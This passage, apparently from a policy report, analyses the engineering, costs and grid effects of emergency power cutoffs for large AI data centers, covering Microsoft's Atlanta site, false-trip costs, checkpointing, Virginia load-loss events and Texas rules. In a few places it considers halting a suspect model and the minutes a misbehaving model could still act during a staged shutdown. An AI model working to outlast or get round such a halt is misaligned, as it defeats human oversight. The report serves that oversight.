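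This calculation understates the cost of running without backup because it leaves out the time needed to restart servers after a brief dip in power crashes them. If ten short disturbances a year each left the accelerators idle for two hours, the lost hardware time would cost $55 million over five years, or about $87,000 per megawatt. Backup still looks expensive compared with that loss, but an operator with a worse grid connection or a slower restart might buy it.

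Microsoft's choice shows that at least one large AI operator will let its accelerators stop in a blackout to save money. Some other big AI sites have also opened with little backup power, according to the Uptime Institute, although the recent trend is toward more. These companies may still not welcome a cutoff, because blackouts are rare and usually end within hours, while a regulator's shutdown order could last for weeks and interrupt an important training run.

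The Atlanta design also has two features that matter to anyone who wants to add a cutoff:

- **Energy storage.** Microsoft uses on-site storage to smooth out the power swings that large training jobs cause. It doesn't say how long the storage could run the accelerators. Opening the utility breaker might leave the storage connected, so a cutoff needs breakers between the storage and the racks.
- **A separate building for everything else.** According to Lockwood, whose website covers supercomputer design, Fairwater sites keep their storage and ordinary processors in an air-cooled building beside the accelerator hall. That makes it easier to halt the accelerators without cutting off the stored weights. Microsoft's statement about backup covers only the accelerators, so the other building may well have a UPS and generators.

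Single power cords make a halt more reliable because they leave only one path to cut. In the illustrative circuit with two breakers in series on each path, shutdown fails in about one in 280 emergencies with two paths and about one in 420 with one. But the operator loses the second path's protection against a breaker that opens by mistake, and maintenance staff can no longer test the breakers on one path while the other carries the load.

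The breakers themselves would add little to the cost of such a site. Microsoft arranges its racks in rows of 1,360 kilowatts, so 636 megawatts would fill about 470 rows and, at two breakers per row, require about 940 breakers. Even at $25,000 for each breaker and its wiring, they would add only about a tenth of a percent to the capital cost. The operator would save money by fitting coils to breakers it already had to buy.

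### The price of a false trip

Spread evenly over five years, $24.1 billion is about $550,000 an hour. If a false trip left the whole site idle for eight hours while staff found the cause, reset the breakers and restarted the machines, it would waste about $4.4 million of hardware time. That would put it among the most expensive fifth of the outages in the Uptime Institute's survey.

Multiplying by the false-trip rates for the hold-in circuit gives a yearly cost:

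| What causes the false trips | False trips a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 0.1 | $440,000 |
| Two relays, either of which can halt the hall | 0.2 | $880,000 |
| Three relays, two of which must agree, failing independently | 0.00016 | $700 |
| The same three relays, with 10 percent of failures in common | 0.01 | $44,000 |
| A monitor that raises one false alarm a month | 12 | $53 million |

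The three relays cost about $44,000 a year, counting common-cause failures, which is trivial for a site whose hardware costs $4.8 billion a year.

The false-alarm rate in the last row is invented, since no one has published one for a monitor wired to a power cutoff. One false alarm a month would cost over a thousand times as much as the relays, though the lost time would be about 1 percent of the site's operating hours. An operator might accept that loss if it thought the monitor was catching real problems, but otherwise it would be tempted to bypass the monitor.

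At a site with single power cords, the breakers would cost more than the relays. Suppose each breaker opens by mistake once a century and idles its row for eight hours. With two breakers in series on every row, the average row would stop by mistake once in 50 years, costing the whole site about $88,000 a year.

Testing costs more than false trips because a full test happens every year and idles the site for eight hours, which costs the same $4.4 million as a false trip. A designer who wants to cut costs should therefore shorten the test before trying to improve the relays. If staff could finish the test in one hour, between training runs, it would cost $550,000.

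#### What the estimate leaves out

The five-year life is an assumption. If the operator expected the chips to be obsolete in three years, an idle hour would cost about $917,000. But part of the $24.1 billion went to buildings and electrical equipment that should last much longer than five years, which would lower the hourly figure. An idle site would also save about $38,000 an hour in electricity at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, or 7 percent of the hourly hardware cost at a five-year life.

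Contract penalties would add to the cost, as would idle time at any other site working on the same training run. Lost revenue is harder to count because it partly overlaps with the cost of wasted hardware. A company buys accelerators to earn revenue from them, so adding both in full would count some of the loss twice.

Hardware damage could change the estimated cost most. If a sudden halt ruined one-thousandth of the equipment by value, replacing it would cost $24 million, more than five times as much as eight idle hours. According to *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*, a case summary by the law firm White & Case, the AI data center developer Crusoe told Texas regulators that having to shut down within 30 minutes would cause hardware failures across its server clusters and could lose data. The regulators rejected the argument only because they considered the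 grid more important, and they didn't establish whether such shutdowns damage equipment. Crusoe was trying to avoid the requirement, so its claim needs independent testing. An operator could begin by power-cycling a few racks many times and counting the failures.

### How much training work a halt destroys

A sudden halt also erases the training work done since the last checkpoint. A run that saves every 30 minutes would lose an average of 15 minutes of work, worth about $138,000, or 3 percent of the cost of an eight-hour false trip. Saving every four hours would raise the average loss to $1.1 million.

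Letting a facility save its work during a ten-minute timed stop would spare the operator about $138,000 each time. If there were any real suspicion that a model was misbehaving, that would be a small benefit compared with the risk of running it for ten more minutes.

Training runs also stop often for other reasons. Meta reported in 2024 that a training run for its largest Llama 3 model, on 16,384 accelerators, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. The run still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training. A cutoff that trips falsely once in ten years, or even once a year, would hardly add to that number of interruptions. Each false trip would be larger in scale, though, because it would shut down every machine at once, while most of Meta's interruptions came from single faulty parts that staff or software could work around.

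A short calculation gives the best interval between checkpoints. Let *d* be the time that training pauses to save, *M* the average time between interruptions and *T* the interval. Saving uses up a share *d*/*T* of the run. Each interruption destroys *T*/2 of work on average, which adds a share *T*/(2*M*). The total loss is

*d*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

and it is smallest when the two terms are equal, at

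*T* = √(2*dM*)

If saving takes half a minute and interruptions come every 186 minutes, as they did for Meta, the best interval between saves is about 14 minutes. If a run used ten times as many accelerators, each as likely to fail as Meta's, interruptions would come every 19 minutes and the best interval would fall to about 4 minutes. Newer hardware may be more reliable, and newer software can often save without stopping the run, so neither figure describes a particular site today. But larger runs still have to save more often anyway, so a halt loses fewer minutes of training.

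The restart time is harder to estimate. Staff have to restore power in stages, check the cooling and the network, replace parts that failed, and load the checkpoint onto every machine. Microsoft doesn't publish a restart time for Atlanta, but a company could measure its own during the annual test.

Some work could move while Atlanta was down. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*, a trade article written partly with an AI model, says Microsoft's dedicated network carries copies of checkpoints between sites. Pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, usually stays at one site because its chips have to exchange results quickly. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and testing, can move to the other campus when one has trouble with power or cooling.

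Automatically transferring jobs to another campus would reduce the cost of a false trip, if that campus had spare accelerators. But the halt procedure would need to suspend the transfer until somebody had decided whether the alarm was real.

### Customers waiting for an answer

Inference doesn't need checkpoints, because most requests finish within seconds or minutes and customers can resend them. But customers notice immediately when the service stops.

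Availability of 99.99 percent allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year, so a single eight-hour halt would use up nine years' allowance. A cutoff that trips falsely once in a century would add less than five minutes a year on average, but a single relay that trips once in ten years would average 48 minutes a year, leaving almost nothing for other failures. Customers in the year of a false trip would still lose the full eight hours, and their contracts may entitle them to a refund.

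Sending requests to other sites helps only if those sites have spare capacity. If five equal sites share the work and one halts, each of the other four must take on a quarter more work. Holding that capacity in reserve would leave a fifth of the fleet idle, which would cost vastly more than the false trips it guarded against. A company that also trains models can provide the reserve more cheaply by pausing training at the sites still running and using those accelerators to serve customers. According to Data Center Frontier, Microsoft's cloud chief Scott Guthrie wants any accelerator in the network to be available for any job, as long as the distance doesn't slow the work too much.

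Training and live services therefore suit different cutoffs. A training hall could have a circuit that trips easily, because a false trip would leave the machines idle for a while and lose a few minutes of work. A hall that serves hospitals or banks might need stronger evidence before halting automatically.

### When 1,500 megawatts disappears

A halt would also affect other electricity customers. Generators have to produce as much power as customers use at every moment. If a large customer stops suddenly, the surplus speeds up the generators, and the grid's frequency rises above its normal level, which is 60 hertz in North America. Voltage near the customer also rises, because the lines are carrying less power. If either goes too high, equipment starts disconnecting to prevent damage, which can cause a wider failure.

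On July 10, 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data center load in Virginia dropped off the grid. Until then, grid operators had paid less attention to the sudden loss of customers than to the sudden loss of power stations, which they had long planned for. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, reconstructs the event in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

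1. At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Automatic equipment disconnected the line in 42 milliseconds.
2. Most faults on overhead lines clear by themselves, so the equipment tried to reconnect the line, three times from each end. The short circuit was still there. The result was six faults in 82 seconds, each lasting less than 70 milliseconds.
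3. During each fault, the local voltage fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal. UPSs in the data centers switched to battery.
4. Many of the data centers had controls that counted these dips. After three within a minute, the controls moved the site to backup power and kept it there until someone switched it back by hand. About 1,260 megawatts dropped off at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off for hours.

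No utility breaker had cut these customers off. Their own equipment disconnected them, and as far as uptime engineers were concerned it worked properly.

The grid withstood the disturbance. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 107 percent of normal, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, devices that raise the voltage on heavily loaded lines.

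A much larger event followed two years later in the same area. PJM, which runs the grid there and in much of the eastern United States, reports that a mechanical failure disabled a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia on July 22, 2026. Data centers drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. Losing that load raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts of load to drop off the grid. PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 megawatts, less than the two losses combined, perhaps because some sites had already returned. Operators restored the balance in nine minutes, within the 30 that NERC allows, and PJM reported no significant effect on reliability.

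These events are the best available evidence of how a halt would affect the grid, because the grid loses the same load whether a data center stops computing or switches to its own generators. They suggest that the eastern grid could absorb an instant halt at one site. If frequency rises in proportion to the lost load, cutting off 636 megawatts in Atlanta would raise it by about 0.02 hertz. The effect on local voltage would need separate study, since it depends on the lines and equipment around the site.

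The second wave in 2026 is a reason not to rely on that too much. A halt at one large site could raise the voltage enough to push neighboring sites onto backup power, and the grid would then lose several times as much load as intended.

### How much load Texas can lose

Texas has less room for error because most of the state has its own grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), with limited connections to its neighbors. ERCOT has been trying to work out how much load it can lose at once. Its first study, described in ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025), used the worst moment ERCOT could find in its records, 2:47 a.m. on March 12, 2024, when power plants had the least room to reduce their output. The study also assumed that the lost load would stay off, as it would in a halt.

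ERCOT's *Status Update Effectiveness of Transmission Upgrades Load Loss* (September 2025) put the limit on load loss at 2,600 megawatts. ERCOT has since settled on 3,200 megawatts. If the grid loses more load than that, the rise in frequency could lead to cascading outages across the system, according to ERCOT's *NOGRR Comments* (2026).

A little physics shows why operators can't simply react. At first the surplus power goes into speeding up the generators' spinning parts. If those parts store energy *E* at frequency *f*, a surplus *P* raises the frequency at a rate of

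*P* × *f* / (2*E*)

Suppose the grid's spinning generators store 120,000 megawatt-seconds of energy on a quiet night. Losing 1,000 megawatts of demand would raise the frequency by 0.25 hertz per second, and losing 3,200 would raise it by 0.8. Texas expects large data centers to run indefinitely at up to 61.2 hertz. With no response from power plants, the frequency would pass that limit in about five seconds after the smaller loss and 1.5 seconds after the larger one. Automatic controls would slow the rise, but a person could not react in time. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says the events it has observed happen within seconds and leave "little or no room for real-time responses".

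Two Texas limits bear on the design of a large AI site. Both appear in Huang (2026), in *PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load*, an ERCOT presentation:

- **1,000 megawatts.** A new project must not connect in such a way that one ordinary equipment failure on the grid would cut off more than this. The rule covers projects that submitted their connection studies from June 2025 onward.
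- **3,200 megawatts.** ERCOT has proposed this as the most load, in total, that any such event may remove. If a planned connection would exceed it, the grid companies could look for a transmission upgrade costing less than $200 million, allow the customer less power, or order reductions in real time. The proposal was still pending in June 2026.

ERCOT wrote both limits for grid faults and did not mention data centers that halt themselves on purpose. But a gigawatt site with a single cutoff could remove as much load as the first limit allows, and three or four such sites halting together would reach the second.

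Sensitive equipment has already used up much of the margin. Cheng and Huang's *Interim LL VRT Assessment Update* (2026) identifies four groups of large customers that could each drop more than 3,200 megawatts in a single disturbance once they reach their approved size. None of the four was drawing that much in June 2026. The two groups in West Texas could drop 5,438 and 5,914 megawatts, according to ERCOT's *Final Interim LL VRT assessment update* (2026).

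The risk of a sudden loss of load costs money even if nothing trips. *Engaging with Large Loads*, from the grid engineers' association ESIG, explains that ERCOT has lowered how much power it allows over some groups of lines, because a sudden loss of load behind them would push the flow past the safe limit. Power plants in those areas have to produce less than they could. If a cutoff made sudden losses more likely, other customers could end up paying for these lower limits.

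#### Rules for staying connected

Texas responded with a rule that tells large data centers to stay connected through ordinary disturbances. The Public Utility Commission of Texas approved it on July 9, 2026, and it took effect on August 1. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) sets out the voltages and times:

| Voltage, as a share of normal | How long the site must stay connected |
|---|---|
| 90 to 110 percent | Indefinitely |
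| 80 to 90 percent | 2 seconds |
| 50 to 80 percent | 0.5 seconds |
| 35 to 50 percent | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35 percent | 0.15 seconds |

During a deep voltage dip, the site may draw less power, but it must return to at least 90 percent of its earlier level within two seconds of the voltage recovering. All six dips in Virginia were short enough to fall under this rule. Sites that were already running or had finished most of their paperwork by November 14, 2025, are exempt.

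The rule could be a problem for a Texas copy of the Atlanta design. A server's own capacitors can power it for only 10 to 20 milliseconds, so without a UPS the servers could crash during a 150-millisecond dip, and they couldn't restart within two seconds. The operator would need extra capacitors or some other fast storage in or near the racks. A Texas site can therefore omit hours of backup power, but it probably still needs about a second of it.

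The frequency part of the rule excuses a site that disconnects under a utility's emergency program or as part of a paid grid service, but it doesn't list a safety halt. If a false trip coincided with a grid disturbance, ERCOT could require the operator to investigate, submit a plan and fix the problem, and could keep the site disconnected if it posed an imminent risk to the grid. An operator planning a cutoff would want to settle this with ERCOT beforehand.

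The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC on July 16, 2026, to file its first enforceable standards for computing loads by the end of the year. PJM expects the requirements on staying connected to follow in 2027. NERC and PJM each sent FERC a proposal in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). The Texas rule may become the national model, since a draft NERC white paper recommends it as a baseline, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*.

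### Cutting at once or ramping down

Grid operators would prefer a large site to reduce its load gradually, so that power plants have time to lower their output. A gigawatt site that ramped down over ten minutes would shed 100 megawatts a minute, while the breakers in a hold-in circuit would cut the full load in well under a second. The slower ramp would disrupt the grid less but leave some of the accelerators running until it ended.

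No national rule yet limits how fast a data center may deliberately shut down. NERC's May 2026 alert to grid companies, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, recommends that planners find out how many megawatts per minute each site could shed or add. It also recommends that they collect details of any protective device that could disconnect a site, and study what would happen if many sites disconnected at once. The recommendations are not mandatory, but they mean that an operator who installed a cutoff should expect to describe it to the utility, which could then set a limit in the connection agreement.

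There are several ways to reconcile the two demands:

- **Open the breakers in stages.** A gigawatt hall could have 20 groups of racks, each with its own hardware timer. When the hold-in signal stopped, one group would lose power every 30 seconds and the last would go after nine and a half minutes. The racks running the suspect model should go first, right after the outside network connections. The last group would still have several minutes in which to do damage inside the building.
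- **Put another load in place of the accelerators.** Operators test generators with load banks, which are essentially large electric heaters. If load banks switched on as the accelerators went off, the computing would stop at once while the grid saw a smooth decline. Ramping a gigawatt down to zero over ten minutes would turn about 83 megawatt-hours into heat, and a one-minute ramp only about 8. The expensive part is the power rating, because the heaters would have to take nearly the full gigawatt at the start. Batteries could absorb some of it if they weren't already full.
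- **Accept the jolt.** Both Texas and the eastern grid could probably survive the sudden loss of one gigawatt, though not with perfect comfort for the neighbors. An operator could reserve the instant cut for the emergency button and use a ramp for every automatic halt.

The third option seems reasonable for one site, given how rarely anyone should need the button, but it gets worse as the number of sites grows. Suppose Texas had 20 AI sites of a gigawatt each and the government ordered all of them to halt. Cutting them off together would remove more than six times the load that ERCOT's limit allows. If they shut down in groups of three, with ten minutes between groups for the grid to recover, the last group would stop an hour after the first. A national shutdown plan therefore needs a schedule, and somebody has to decide in advance which sites are the most dangerous.

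ControlAI's proposed drills would have the same problem. If every advanced AI service stopped for five minutes at the same time, the sudden drop in load and its sudden return could each be harder on the grid than the accidents in Virginia. Chip licenses might be easier or harder on the grid, depending on when they expire. If the authority stopped renewing one-hour licenses, the load would fade over an hour if they expired at random times, but drop all at once if they all expired on the hour.

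Accidental shutdowns could also hit many sites at once. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an Amazon Web Services electrical engineer giving his own views, blames the Virginia events partly on companies that used the same design on campus after campus, which made thousands of devices react alike. Cutoffs that share a design could have the same problem. If a dozen halls relied on the same monitoring software, one bad update could halt them all. That false trip might cost each operator a few million dollars and black out part of a state.

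A large load that returns suddenly is as hard to balance as one that leaves suddenly, so NERC advises grid operators to put reconnection rates into their agreements with large customers. A manual reset makes it easier to coordinate the return, because people on site can call the grid operator before they close the breakers. But a slow return adds to the cost of a false trip. If the utility limited the increase to 2 megawatts a minute, the 636-megawatt Atlanta site would need more than five hours to reach full power. The hardware time lost during those hours would be worth about $1.5 million.

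### What Texas already requires

In 2025 Texas passed a law, Senate Bill 6, that gives its grid operator more control over large customers. The main provisions are in Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*:

- **Curtailment equipment.** Utilities must have a procedure for cutting the load of customers that connect at transmission voltage after December 31, 2025, and must have any necessary equipment in place before the customer connects. They use it during firm load shed, when the grid is so short of power that utilities have to cut off customers who are paying for uninterrupted service. Certain critical industrial and natural gas facilities are exempt.
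- **Backup generators.** Customers covered by the law's connection standards, which generally apply to new sites above 75 megawatts, have to disclose their backup generators. If the generators can carry at least half the site's demand, ERCOT can have the utility order the customer to use them or reduce its load, once other options in the market have run out.
- **Paid reductions.** ERCOT has to set up a service that pays large customers to reduce demand in an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice.

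Advocates of a shutdown power have asked that data centers disclose information about their backup generators and have equipment that can cut the load. Texas has shown that a state can require both without first deciding whether any AI system is dangerous.

But a data center can comply with a curtailment order under this law without halting its computers. The Legislature wanted to save electricity in a shortage, and a site that switches to diesel saves as much grid power as one that turns its computers off. The order lets the customer choose between using backup generators and reducing load. Halting the computers in an AI emergency would require a different legal power and a breaker between the generators and the computers.

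Data centers that share a connection with an existing power plant face stricter rules. Crusoe's complaint about hardware damage concerned a proposed 260-megawatt AI data center, planned with Google, next to a Texas wind farm. On July 24, 2026, the Public Utility Commission of Texas ordered that the data center be able to disconnect fully from the grid within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction, without compensation. ERCOT must give an hour's warning when it can. White & Case reports that the commission regarded the hardware risk as a commercial trade-off the developer had accepted in return for a faster connection.

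That trade can be good for the developer. At Atlanta's cost per megawatt, the hardware in a 260-megawatt site would be worth about $225,000 an hour, so an eight-hour emergency would waste $1.8 million. If the chips were already in the building, getting power a month sooner would be worth about $164 million, as much as 91 such emergencies would waste. Savalia thinks that data centers willing to reduce their load on request will get connected fastest, and that they can do so with largely the same equipment that keeps them connected through faults. His employer would gain from faster connections, but the figures above support his view.

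An operator that installed staged breakers to satisfy the grid would already have much of what an AI halt requires: separate groups of racks, tested switching and a restart plan agreed with the utility. It would still have to add the hold-in signal and the manual reset, and make sure that no battery or generator could feed the racks from downstream of the breakers.

However, White & Case suggests that the 30-minute requirement in the same rules may also encourage data centers to buy long-duration storage or build isolated power systems, so that they can leave the grid without stopping work. The site beside the wind farm already has 933 megawatts of off-grid gas turbines under construction. These investments would make it easier for the grid operator to disconnect an AI facility, but harder for a government to halt one by asking the utility to cut its power.
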